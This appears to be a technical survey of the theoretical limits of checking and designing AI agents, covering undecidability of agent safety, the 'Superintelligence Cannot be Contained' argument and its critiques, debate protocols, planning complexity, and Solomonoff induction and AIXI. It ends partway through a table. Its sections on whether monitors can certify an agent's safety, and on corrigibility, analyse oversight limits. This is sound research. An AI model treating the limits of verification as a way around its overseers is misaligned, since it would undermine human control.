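Suppose there were a program V that took the text of any agent program and determined whether the agent never takes action X, whatever it observes. V could then solve the halting problem. Given a program p and an input x, one can write an agent program that does the following at each time step:

1. Run p on x for one more step.
2. If p has not halted yet, wait.
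3. If p has halted, take action X.

This agent ignores its observations. It takes action X if p halts on x, and otherwise it waits forever. V would therefore answer "never" for this agent exactly when p runs forever on x. Since no program decides the halting problem, V cannot exist.

The proof of Rice's theorem is similar, but it replaces the waiting agent with a program that never answers, and X with some behaviour that has the opposite property. The theorem is about functions from inputs to outputs, whereas an agent interacts with an environment. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) applies the theorem to agents by treating the agent and a simulated environment as one program. Its input describes the task and any random events, and its output is the resulting history. The theorem then covers every property of an agent's behaviour that some agents have and others lack.

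"Never takes action X" is a Π₁ property, so running the agent can reveal a violation but cannot rule one out. Other requirements are harder still to check. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, compared three of them:

| Requirement | Can a program confirm every violation? | Can a program confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never take action X | Yes | No |
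| Publish the same output whatever the value of a secret | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

Two agents illustrate the last row. The first answers request number n unless the program p halts within n steps, so it answers every request exactly when p runs forever. The second answers requests only after p has halted, so it violates the requirement exactly when p runs forever. A program that could confirm every case of compliance, or one that could confirm every violation, could therefore confirm that p runs forever whenever it does, which is impossible in general.

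An agent that is hard to check can be short and easy to read. Pérez-Acle's example goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and takes the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The agent is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody had proved when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. In a test, the program examined every even number up to 2,000,004 without taking the action. Whether this one agent is safe is still decidable in the technical sense, since either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" answers the question correctly.

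### The containment argument

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) used a reduction of this kind in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* to argue that nobody can guarantee the safety of a superintelligence, an agent far more intelligent than any human. They considered a function Harm(R, D) that determines whether a program R harms humans when run on input D. A control program would run R only if Harm returned "no". They described a program that runs a Turing machine T on an input I and harms humans once T halts. Harm would return "yes" for this program exactly when T halts on I, so computing Harm would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

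To extend the result from all programs to one superintelligent program, they also assumed that a superintelligence could simulate any Turing machine, that its input would be the state of the world and could contain any program, and that its language would include an operation that harms humans. No program could then determine on which inputs the superintelligence does harm. They concluded that any practical check would have an error rate above zero, even if very small.

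Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge disagreed in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). They pointed out that engineers want to check particular programs, not arbitrary ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but mathematicians can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. They also rejected the assumption that a superintelligence would run arbitrary programs as subroutines, since engineers could design a very capable system that does not.

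Even a system that does run arbitrary programs may be easy to check. Consider an agent that runs any program its user types in and displays the result on a screen, but has no instruction for opening the valve. It can simulate every Turing machine, yet a look at its code is enough to show that it never opens the valve. The containment argument needs an agent in which the outcome of an arbitrary computation can trigger the harmful action. (A message on the screen might persuade somebody to open the valve. To rule this out, a checker would need a model of how people react, and Alfonseca and colleagues left the definition of harm open.)

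A checker can also be built to err only by blocking harmless runs. The control program in the argument has to allow every harmless run as well as block every harmful one. A checker that blocks whatever it can't show to be harmless will never allow a harmful run, but it may block so much that the agent is useless. Alfonseca and colleagues set formal verification aside for a similar reason. They argued that it works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, while a machine that helps with epidemics or climate change would need a general programming language and information about the whole world. Computability theory does not establish this claim about what useful agents require. CSER concedes that the consequences of a complex program may be very hard to predict in practice.

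The same gap between a class and its members affects later arguments. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem to argue that any sufficiently powerful AI model will be unpredictable. But a system may be entirely predictable in the ways that matter to its users even if some questions about it are undecidable.

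### Agents that change, and machines of every size

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) extended the argument to agents that rewrite themselves. Let Φ be a computable rule that turns each program into its successor. If Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe, then under some technical conditions no algorithm can decide for every program whether Φ preserves its safety status. This follows from Rice's theorem, because having a successor with the same safety status is a property of what a program computes.

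Gumbau Mezquita concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. That does not follow. Imagine a program whose nth version answers every question with the number n. Its behaviour changes with every version, but it is easy to prove that no version ever takes action X. The theorem rules out a general test for all programs, not a proof about one program and its successors. (An agent that has to prove its own successors safe meets a separate obstacle, Löb's theorem.)

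Gumbau Mezquita also argues that checking remains impossible even if all machines are finite, provided their size has no limit. The argument relies on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. First-order logic can describe a table in which each row shows the tape and state of a Turing machine at one moment. For any machine M, one can write a sentence that is true of a finite table exactly when the table records a complete run of M that ends in a halt. Such a table exists if and only if M halts, so the sentence's negation is true in every finite structure exactly when M runs forever. A program that listed all sentences true in every finite structure would therefore eventually confirm, for each M that runs forever, that it does. No program can do this, so no program can list those sentences.

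Therefore, no algorithm can confirm every true safety claim about finite systems of all sizes, although an algorithm can check any single finite system exhaustively. The operators of the chemical plant usually have one computer of known size, so the theorem does not apply to them. Even claims about all sizes often have proofs. For example, it takes one line of induction to prove that two tit-for-tat machines cooperate in every round of a game of any finite length.

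### Whether guaranteed halting is enough

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no program can check arbitrary agents, and propose building agents that always halt. An ordinary feed-forward neural network always halts because it performs a fixed number of operations and then produces an output. If its input has L bits, a checker can run it on all 2ᴸ inputs and use a program called a judge function to determine whether each output is acceptable for its input.

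Testing a network on every input is possible in principle but rarely practical. There are about 10²³⁶ possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, for example. Better methods exist for some networks, but a fast general method is unlikely. According to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), Agarwal proved in 2026 that checking a nontrivial alignment property over all inputs is NP-hard for feed-forward networks.

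Melo and colleagues note that a loop can break the guarantee. A language model produces each piece of text in a limited time, but an agent that calls the model repeatedly may run forever. They suggest adding a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps.

They also write that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable, alignment in particular, but this is true only if the number of possible inputs is also limited. The agent in the reduction above finishes computing and produces an action at every time step, yet no program can determine for all such agents whether they ever take action X. Matos (2016), in *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions*, discusses programs that always halt because the number of repetitions of each loop is fixed before the loop starts. Whether such a program outputs 0 for at least one input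 is still undecidable. For example, a program could take a number t as input and output 0 if p halts on x within t steps, and 1 otherwise. This program always halts, but it outputs 0 for some t exactly if p halts on x.

Because these programs always halt, some questions about them are easy to decide, such as whether a program outputs 0 on input 7, which can be checked by running it. Rice's theorem is therefore false for programs of this kind, and Hoyrup (2015), in *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions*, determined which properties a program can confirm. The basic decidable properties either fix finitely many outputs or limit how complex the sequence of outputs may be as it grows longer. A sequence's complexity is the position of the first program that produces it in a list of all programs of this kind. A program can confirm a property exactly when the property is a computable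 union of combinations of these basic ones, which excludes "never outputs 0".

The check by Melo and colleagues is possible because fixed-length inputs and a fixed lifetime leave only finitely many histories. In 2025, Aran Nayebi found a similar contrast for corrigibility, meaning that an agent lets people correct it or switch it off. No program can decide whether an arbitrary agent that an attacker has modified will ever violate corrigibility, but a randomized algorithm can certify safety over a limited number of steps in polynomial time.

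Melo and colleagues also propose a way to avoid checking the network. The judge function examines each output as the system runs, and a harmless default replaces any output it rejects, so every final output passes by construction. The method requires a judge that is fast and correct, and they consider defining one the main difficulty. A judge that sees one output at a time may also miss actions that are harmful only in combination.

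### Machines with a limited memory

Every real computer has finite memory, and a machine with n bits of memory is a finite automaton with at most 2ⁿ states. To find out whether it can ever take action X, a checker can mark the starting state, then every state that some observation leads to from there, and so on until no new states turn up. The method always works, but the number of states doubles with each extra bit:

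| Memory | Number of states | Time to visit them all at a billion per second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 18 minutes |
| 60 bits | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37 years |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 38 million years |
| 8 megabytes | a number with about 20 million digits | a number of years with about 20 million digits |

A program's text is usually much shorter than a list of its states, but deciding from the text whether the program ever takes action X is PSPACE-hard. Every problem in PSPACE has a program that solves it with a polynomial amount of memory, and one can alter that program to take action X exactly when its answer is yes. Determining whether the altered program ever takes action X then solves the original problem. A polynomial-time checker that is always right would therefore imply that P = PSPACE.

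Gumbau Mezquita states that if P and PSPACE differ, some properties have no subexponential checking procedure. That assumption rules out only polynomial-time procedures. The best procedure might still take about 2^√n steps, which is subexponential but grows faster than any polynomial.

Pérez-Acle derived a bound for programs with a time limit of T steps that needs no unproved assumption about complexity classes. Suppose a checker always determines correctly whether a program takes action X within T steps. A short program can run the checker on the program's own text, take action X if the checker predicts that it won't, and otherwise do nothing. If the checker finished early, the program would have time to make the prediction wrong. On an efficient computer, the checker must therefore take at least a fixed fraction of T steps, so it can't be much faster than running the program in isolation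 for T steps. This proof does not limit the program's memory. An exponential bound for machines with n bits of memory would prove that P and PSPACE differ.

Such self-referring programs are contrived, and violations are usually easy to find in random programs. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million programs of 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6% took the forbidden action, and among the programs whose behaviour could be determined, a trial run of 128 steps was enough to find every violation. This is weak evidence about real agents, because random programs seldom produce long delays, whereas an agent may have been built to wait for a particular date or message.

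### Help from an untrusted prover

A checker can avoid these limits by passing only programs that it can show to be safe. For example, the Linux kernel's eBPF verifier admits small extension programs only if it can prove them safe. It also rejects some safe programs, and Pérez-Acle showed that any checker that never passes an unsafe program must do the same. Consider a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and takes action X if it finds one. The checker can't certify this program without making it unsafe, so the program searches forever and is safe. Such a program needs to be only slightly longer than the checker.

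Proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee introduced in 1996, requires a program's supplier to find a formal proof of its safety and attach it. The user runs a small proof checker and doesn't have to trust the supplier. Gumbau Mezquita notes that an agent that must supply such proofs can't take safe actions whose proofs are too complex. He also argues that a supervisor weaker than the agent can inspect only a finite part of its behaviour and will miss violations elsewhere. This is true of a supervisor that tests inputs one by one, but a valid proof covers infinitely many inputs at once.

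Some safe programs may have no short proof of safety. If every n-bit machine that never takes action X had a proof of polynomial length, NP would equal PSPACE, which most theorists doubt. Interactive proofs can help. In these, a polynomial-time checker asks a powerful but untrusted prover a series of random questions and accepts a tiny probability of error. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that IP = PSPACE, which means that such a checker can verify exactly the statements in PSPACE. The method translates the statement into claims about polynomials. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a false claim will almost certainly fail at a point the checker picks at random.

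Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018) having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. They showed that, if both play perfectly, a polynomial-time judge can decide any question in PSPACE. Suppose the question is whether a 40-bit machine that receives no observations takes action X within 2⁴⁰ steps, and that one of its bits records whether it has done so. Debater A states the memory's contents at the end and at the halfway point. Debater B chooses the half it considers wrong, A states the contents at the middle of that half, and they repeat this. After 40 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. B can always choose a half that contains an error if A's original claim was false, and A can win by answering truthfully if it was true.

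The judge in this example does not have to run the trillion steps, but the debaters do, because they need to know what the memory contains at each point. In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed a debate in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if its opponent uses exponentially many. However, a dishonest debater could still split a false claim into so many smaller ones that neither side could find the error. In 2025, the same researchers proposed a debate in which one side splits up the claim and the other estimates the probability that each part is true. An honest debater can then win with about as much computation as its opponent, provided that small errors in these probabilities do not change the conclusion.

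## The computational cost of planning, inference and learning

Designing a good agent can be as hard as checking one, even when the designer knows exactly how the environment works. The difficulty often depends more on what the agent can observe than on the size of the environment. Planning can be easy in an environment with thousands of states if the agent can always observe the current state, but impossible to automate in one with nine states if the agent observes nothing.

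### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) has finite sets of states and actions. For each state and action, it specifies a reward and the probability of each next state. The agent always sees the current state, and the planner knows all the probabilities and rewards, so there is nothing to learn. The planner must find a policy that maximizes expected total reward over a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. If the process never ends, it maximizes expected discounted or average reward instead.

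The planner can work backwards from the end. With one step left, the best action in each state is the one with the highest immediate reward. With two steps left, the planner adds the expected value of the next state, which it has already computed, to each action's immediate reward and picks the action with the highest total. It repeats this for each earlier step. For 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, this takes about a billion multiplications, although there are 10^(100,000) ways to assign an action to each state at each step.

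Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that computing an optimal policy is P-complete under log-space reductions in the finite-horizon, discounted and average-cost versions of the problem. Dividing the work among many processors is therefore unlikely to speed it up dramatically. If every action has only one possible outcome, however, fast parallel methods exist.

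### Hidden states and policy trees

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent receives an observation that may reveal only part of the state, or be wrong. It can summarize what it knows in a belief, a probability distribution over the states. If the agent has belief b, takes action a and observes o, its new probability for state s′ is

b′(s′) = Σₛ b(s) · T(o, s′ | s, a) / Pr(o | b, a),

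where T is the probability of observing o and moving to s′ from s, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

In a standard example, a tiger is behind one of two doors, with equal probability. The agent loses 100 points for opening the tiger's door, gains 10 for opening the other, and loses 1 each time it listens. Listening identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. After hearing the tiger on the left once, the agent assigns probability 0.85 to the tiger being there, and opening the right door would lose 6.5 points on average. If it hears the tiger on the left again, the probability rises to 0.97, and opening the right door would gain 6.7 points on average.

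A policy for a POMDP is a tree with an action at each node and a branch for each observation that could follow. With two observations and five steps, the tree has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 nodes. If there are two actions, there are 2³¹ possible policies, or about two billion. A sixth step raises the number to 2⁶³. In an MDP with two states and two actions, a five-step policy needs only ten entries, one for each state at each step.

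Deciding whether some policy reaches a given expected reward is in PSPACE if the horizon is not much longer than the problem's description, because the planner can evaluate one branch at a time, as in a game of limited length. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that this decision problem is also PSPACE-hard.

The hardness proof uses a game in which two players take turns setting the variables of a logical formula, and the first player wins if every clause ends up true. In the corresponding POMDP, the agent makes the first player's moves, and the second player's moves are random. One clause is secretly picked at random before the game, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if that clause ends up true. The hidden state only has to record the picked clause, the next variable to set and whether the clause is true yet. Because the agent does not know which clause was picked, it can be certain of the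 reward only if it can make every clause true whatever the random moves are, which is possible exactly when the first player can force a win.

Planning becomes somewhat easier if the policy must have a short description. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* proves that this version is complete for NP^PP, a class between NP and PSPACE. A short policy can serve as a certificate, but checking it means computing its expected reward, which is a hard counting problem. When the agent receives no observations, a policy is just a sequence of actions. The finite-horizon problem is then NP-complete, according to *Ergodic Unobservable MDPs* (2024).

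Planning is harder for a team whose members share a reward but not their observations. The best action for one member depends on what the others will do after observations it has not seen, so the planner must choose every member's policy tree together instead of evaluating one branch at a time. For two agents, the problem is NEXP-complete, and so has no polynomial-time solution, even if the horizon is shorter than the number of states.

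The hardness proof uses the problem of tiling a huge square grid when only certain tiles may be next to each other. Two agents each receive the coordinates of a random cell and name a tile for it. The team fails if the agents name different tiles for the same cell or a forbidden pair for neighbouring cells. Since neither knows the other's cell, they can be sure of success only if both answer from the same valid tiling of the whole grid. Forty bits are enough to specify a cell in a grid of a trillion cells, so a small planning problem can encode a very large tiling problem.

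### Planning without a deadline

If a POMDP has no limit on the number of steps, even deciding whether a good enough policy exists is undecidable. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved this in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* by a reduction from the emptiness problem for probabilistic finite automata. Such an automaton reads a word one letter at a time and moves to a random next state, with probabilities fixed by the letter and its current state. The emptiness problem is to determine whether there is any word for which the automaton's probability of ending in an accepting state is above a given threshold. Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda proved in 1969 that no program can solve it.

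A POMDP can represent the automaton by keeping its states, treating each letter as an action and adding a "stop" action. Stopping takes the agent to a goal if the automaton is in an accepting state, and to a dead end otherwise. Until then the agent always gets the same observation and learns nothing from it, so its plan is a word followed by "stop". The plan reaches the goal with the same probability that the automaton accepts the word. A program that could determine whether some plan succeeds with probability above the threshold would therefore solve the emptiness problem.

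This simple automaton leads to undecidability because its probabilities can have any number of digits. The digits can act as an unlimited memory, even though the automaton has few states. Rote (2025), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness Is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, used them to encode the Post correspondence problem. This is the well-known undecidable problem of determining whether some sequence of given pairs of words, with repeats allowed, spells the same text on both sides. For example, the pairs (a, baa), (ab, aa) and (bba, bb) have the solution 3, 2, 3, 1, which spells bbaabbbaa.

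Rote writes each letter as two digits, so the two texts become decimal fractions, 0.v and 0.w. Each letter that the automaton reads adds one pair of words to the texts. Multiplying the matrices for these letters produces the quantity

−(0.v − 0.w)² + 10^(−2|v|)/99,

where |v| is the number of digits in v. Different texts make the squared difference larger than the second term, so the quantity is positive exactly when the texts match. Further transformations turn the matrices into tables of probabilities, and a word's acceptance probability then exceeds the threshold exactly when the texts match.

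One version of the construction has seven states, fixed transition probabilities and a threshold of 1/7. Only the starting distribution varies. Adding a goal state and a dead-end state gives a single POMDP with nine states. No program can determine, for every initial belief, whether some plan for this POMDP succeeds with probability above 1/7.

In this automaton, each letter brings the probabilities of the states closer to 1/7, so for long words the question concerns tiny differences that an agent could reasonably ignore. Ignoring such differences doesn't make the problem decidable in general, however. *Computing the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) explains that, because of a 1989 construction by Anne Condon and Richard Lipton, no program can tell whether the best probability of reaching a target is above 2/3 or below 1/3. This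 probability is still lower semicomputable, because a planner can compute the best probability of reaching the target within k steps for larger and larger k. But the planner can't tell when its result is close to the true value.

Discounting removes this problem. Madani and colleagues proved that the exact threshold question remains undecidable with discounted rewards, but a planner can come within any chosen margin of the optimum by ignoring steps far enough in the future, as in discounted repeated games. Leike and Hutter list epsilon-optimal behaviour as computable in any known computable environment. This guarantee does not hold for an agent planning under a universal prior.

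### Whether any agent can succeed

Michael Wooldridge studied the agent design problem, a version of planning without probabilities. The problem is to decide whether any agent is certain to succeed at a given task in a given environment. In an achievement task, the agent must reach a goal state within a set number of steps. In a maintenance task, it must avoid all bad states for that many steps. The environment may have several possible responses to an action, and these can depend on the whole history. The agent must succeed whichever responses occur.

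The two types of task turn out to be equally hard. Stewart, in *The complexity of achievement and maintenance problems in agent-based systems*, determined how the complexity of both depends on the number of states and actions:

| States | Actions | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 2 or more | PSPACE-complete |
| 2 | 2 or more | NP-complete |
| 3 or more | 1 | co-NP-complete |
| 2 | 1 | P-complete |

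With two states, one of them the goal, the agent sees the same state at every step until it succeeds, so its plan is a fixed sequence of actions, which can serve as a certificate. With a single action, the agent has no choices, so a "no" answer has a short certificate (a run that fails), as co-NP requires. Three states are enough for PSPACE-hardness because the environment's responses depend on the history, and a short program can make this dependence very complicated. *On the Computational Complexity of Designing Bounded Agents* (Laurence, Dunne and Wooldridge, 2003) reports that the problem is in P if the responses depend only on the current state and action.

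The problem's complexity depends more on the length of the task and the standard of success than on whether the agent must achieve or maintain something. Stewart showed that if the agent must avoid bad states for 2ᵇ steps instead of b, the general problem is complete for the class of problems solvable with exponential memory. With no time limit, it is undecidable. If the agent only has to make success possible rather than certain, the problem is NP-complete.

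Laurence and colleagues also studied how hard it is to decide whether an agent can succeed by choosing its action from the current state alone. This problem is complete for the polynomial-time counterpart of Σ₂, because such an agent exists exactly when some table of actions works for all responses of the environment. Theorists expect this class to be easier than PSPACE. Letting the agent remember a fixed number of recent states and actions does not change the complexity. However, some tasks require a longer memory, so the answer may be "no" even though an agent with more memory would succeed.

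### Forming beliefs and anticipating other players

Updating a belief about the tiger takes one line of arithmetic because there are only two states. A realistic state combines many variables, and thirty yes-or-no variables have about a billion combinations. A Bayesian network compactly describes a probability distribution over these combinations by giving the probabilities of each variable conditional on the few that influence it directly. Inference means computing the probability of one variable given the observed values of others.

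Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. One can turn any 3-SAT formula into a network with a node for each variable, which is true with probability 1/2, a node for whether each clause is true, and further nodes that combine the clauses to determine whether the whole formula is true. The probability that the formula is true is above zero exactly when some assignment satisfies it.

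Probabilities are easy to approximate when there are no observations to take into account. About 18,000 simulations of the network are enough to estimate any probability to within 0.01, with 95% confidence. But if the agent has observed that the formula is true, and only one assignment of its 50 variables satisfies it, then about one simulation in 10¹⁵ will agree with the observation.

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference in Bayesian networks is also NP-hard, even if the estimate may be off by any amount below one half. Suppose a program could estimate, within such an error, the probability that the first variable in a 3-SAT formula is true given that the formula is true. If every satisfying assignment makes the variable true, the estimate is above one half, and if every one makes it false, the estimate is below one half. Choosing the value that the estimate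 favours therefore always leaves at least one satisfying assignment. Repeating this for each variable would solve 3-SAT. Inference is nevertheless fast in networks whose connections form a tree.

An agent that deals with other players also has to anticipate their choices. Best responses to known automata are easy to find, but when all players are choosing at once, theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium. Every finite game has one if the players may randomize, but finding one is PPAD-complete. PPAD contains problems equivalent to following a path through an exponentially large network, in which each node has at most one arrow in and one arrow out. A fast program computes the arrows, and the start of a path is known. The path must end somewhere, so a solution exists, but following it step by step may take exponential time. Linear programming can, however, solve two-player games in polynomial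 time when one side's gain is the other's loss.

Ahunbay, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) asked in *Avoiding the Worst* whether a requirement much weaker than equilibrium would be easier to meet. Players do not randomize, and each only has to avoid an action that is strictly worse than all their other actions, given what everyone else does. In games where small circuits compute the payoffs, deciding whether the players can all do this at once is NP-complete, which makes it as hard as deciding whether the game has an equilibrium without randomization.

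A single player who knows the others' actions can avoid the worst response by comparing a few payoffs, but each change of action may alter which actions are worst for everybody else. This difficulty disappears if some players are allowed to fail. With ten actions each, a player who picks at random avoids the worst one at least 90% of the time, so a fast randomized method can find choices for which 90% of players succeed. Ahunbay and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard for any larger fraction. They also found a class of games, in which each player interacts only with neighbours in a network, where everyone can avoid the worst response and a fast method finds actions that achieve this. Deciding whether such a game has an equilibrium without randomization remains NP-complete.

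### Learning from examples

The problems so far assume that the designer has a description of the environment, whereas machine learning starts from examples. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argued in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", and that AI systems produced in the short run are "at best decoys". In their model, a learner can draw examples of situations paired with human behaviour, and must find a program of limited length that behaves appropriately in new situations noticeably more often than chance. They proved that no polynomial-time learner can always do this unless randomized algorithms can solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time.

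The proof by van Rooij and colleagues does not establish their claim about human behaviour. Guerzhoy (2024) pointed out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof lets the examples come from any distribution that a polynomial-time program can sample. In one such distribution, each situation is the product of two large prime numbers and the appropriate behaviour is to name the primes. A program can generate these examples by choosing the primes first. A learner that failed at this task might still learn everything that people do. The theorem shows that every fast learner fails on some distribution, but van Rooij and colleagues did not show that every fast learner fails on human behaviour.

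The proof uses nothing specific to people, either. If it showed that human behaviour is intractable to learn, it would also show this for recognizing handwritten digits, which programs learned to do decades ago. Guerzhoy argues that a repaired proof would need to define human-like behaviour precisely and account for a learning system's inductive biases, the kinds of pattern it tends to find first. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that learning will succeed.

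### Planning problems with helpful structure

The hardness theorems for planning are also worst-case results. An agent may face only problems whose regularities a specialized method can use, or it may not need the best policy. Chess and Go are at least PSPACE-hard when generalized to boards of any size, yet programs play both far better than people without proving that their moves are optimal. Stewart considers PSPACE-complete problems out of reach of the heuristic methods that solve many NP-complete ones in practice, which is too pessimistic if the aim is only to act well.

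Some restrictions allow guarantees even without a deadline. Fijalkow and colleagues studied POMDPs in which an agent that knows the current state can always work out the next one from its action and observation, so the number of states it considers possible never grows. All MDPs have this property, and so does the tiger problem, since listening does not move the tiger. For these POMDPs, a program can compute the best probability of reaching a target to any desired precision. This makes the problem decidable, but the bound on the program's running time is triply exponential, which is too high to be a practical guarantee.

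It also helps if the agent is certain to learn the exact state again and again, whatever it does, as in a system that occasionally resets itself and signals each reset. In *Revelations*, Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2024) proved that for several kinds of long-run goal, the planner can then ignore the probabilities in a belief and track only which states are possible. Ten states have infinitely many beliefs but only 1,023 nonempty sets of possible states, so an ordinary MDP method can determine whether some policy achieves the goal with probability 1. Adding a visible reset may therefore make an undecidable planning problem decidable. On a version of the tiger problem with this property, the exact method outperformed three deep reinforcement learning methods, though these used default settings and had only 10,000 training steps each.

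## How far from computable the ideal learning agent is

The theorem of van Rooij and colleagues concerns learners that must finish in polynomial time. A learner with unlimited computing power could instead consider every program that might have produced its observations. Ray Solomonoff described a predictor of this kind in the 1960s, and Marcus Hutter extended it in 2000 to AIXI, an agent that also chooses actions. No program can implement either of them, but the arithmetical hierarchy measures exactly how far each is from being computable.

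### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff's method predicts the next bit of a sequence. It relies on a universal machine, a Turing machine that can run any program. The machine reads its program one bit at a time and writes its output to a separate tape, without ever erasing any of it. If coin flips supply the program, the universal prior M(x) is the probability that the output starts with the string x:

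M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|).

The sum covers all programs p whose output starts with x, where |p| is the length of p in bits. A program counts only if no shorter beginning of it already prints x. The weight 2^(−|p|) is the probability that the coin flips produce p, so each extra bit halves a program's weight.

The predicted probability that the next bit after data x is 1 is M(x1)/M(x). Suppose x is a thousand bits of 010101…, a 20-bit program prints this pattern forever, and a 40-bit program prints the same thousand bits and then only zeros. Both programs fit the data, but the shorter one has 2²⁰ (about a million) times the weight.

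Suppose that some program p prints the whole sequence and that the predictor always chooses the likelier bit. The predictor then makes at most |p| errors, however long the sequence is. Each time it is wrong, the correct bit had at most half the weight, so M(x) falls by at least half. But M(x) can never fall below 2^(−|p|), because p always fits the data. The length of the shortest such program is the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, K, so the predictor makes at most K errors.

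If the sequence is random, even a predictor that knows the true probabilities makes errors. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, proved that if this informed predictor makes E errors on average, Solomonoff induction makes at most E + O(√E), provided the probabilities are computable. For predictors that always choose the likelier symbol, Hutter's *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* limits the number of extra errors to

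H + √(4EH + H²),

where H is at most about 0.69 times the complexity of the true distribution, plus a constant. For example, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time costs the informed predictor about 100,000 errors in a million flips. If the distribution's complexity is 100 bits and the constant is negligible, Solomonoff induction makes at most about 5,300 more, or 5%. After 100 million flips, the excess is at most about 0.5%. Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* shows that no predictor can improve on this kind of bound in general.

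### Why a general predictor has no program

For every computable predictor, there is a computable sequence on which it is always wrong. Each bit of the sequence is the opposite of what the predictor predicts after seeing the earlier bits. For example, if a predictor chooses whichever bit has been more common so far, and 0 if there is a tie, the sequence is 101010…, a very simple pattern. Predicting at random does not help much, since the sequence can always continue with the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. Solomonoff induction makes only finitely many errors on every computable sequence, so no program can carry it out.

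Legg (2006) proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that no simple program can learn to predict even all fairly simple sequences. For any predictor, a program only slightly longer can generate a sequence that the predictor never learns to predict. A predictor that eventually predicts every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of about n or more.

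Predictors of nearly this size exist. Let h be the number of programs of at most n bits that print infinite sequences. To predict bit k + 1, the predictor runs all programs of at most n bits in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 bits, then uses bit k + 1 from one whose first k bits match the data. Once k is large enough, only programs with infinite output print that many bits, and the errors stop. The predictor needs about n bits to store h, because no program can compute h from n. If a program could, the predictor would only have to store n, which takes about log n bits, and a predictor that simple cannot learn to predict all these sequences.

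Legg also showed that, beyond some n, a consistent formal system cannot prove that any particular predictor is this powerful. Otherwise, a short program could search through all proofs and print the first predictor proved to be this powerful. That predictor's complexity would be at most about log n, which is again too low. For reasonable choices of formal system and machine, the limit is around n = 1,000. Legg concluded that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

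This conclusion depends on sequences that nobody could generate in practice. Legg proved that one short predictor eventually predicts every sequence for which some program generates the nth bit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps for all large n. Only sequences that take longer to generate can require a complex predictor.

### From prediction to action

AIXI applies the same idea to environments that respond to actions. Each hypothesis ν is a program that gives the probability of a series of percepts e (observations and rewards), given a series of actions a. The mixture ξ averages over all hypotheses:

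ξ(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ), with w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)).

AIXI chooses the action that maximizes expected reward under this mixture. With rewards r between 0 and 1, discount weights γ and a last step m, the next action aₜ is the one that attains the first maximum in

max over aₜ, Σ over eₜ, …, max over aₘ, Σ over eₘ of (γₜrₜ + … + γₘrₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ).

This formula, called expectimax, is the backward calculation for a Markov decision process with whole histories in place of states. If there is no last step, m goes to infinity.

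An example with two levers and two hypotheses shows how the formula handles exploration. The left lever always gives a reward of 0.5. The right lever always gives 0 under one hypothesis, which has probability 3/4, and 1 under the other. With one pull left, the left lever is better, since the right one gives only 0.25 on average. With four pulls left, trying the right lever first gives an expected total reward of 1/4 × 4 + 3/4 × 1.5 = 2.125, because the agent can switch to the left lever if it gets nothing. Always pulling the left lever gives 2. The agent therefore explores when enough time remains to use what it learns, without a separate rule for exploration.

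### Grading the uncomputability

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, placed the universal prior in the arithmetical hierarchy, and their paper on AIXI did the same for agents:

| Object | Level | Limit-computable? |
|---|---|---|
| Universal prior M(x) | Σ₁ (lower semicomputable) | Yes |
| Conditional probability M(x1)/M(x) | Δ₂ | Yes |
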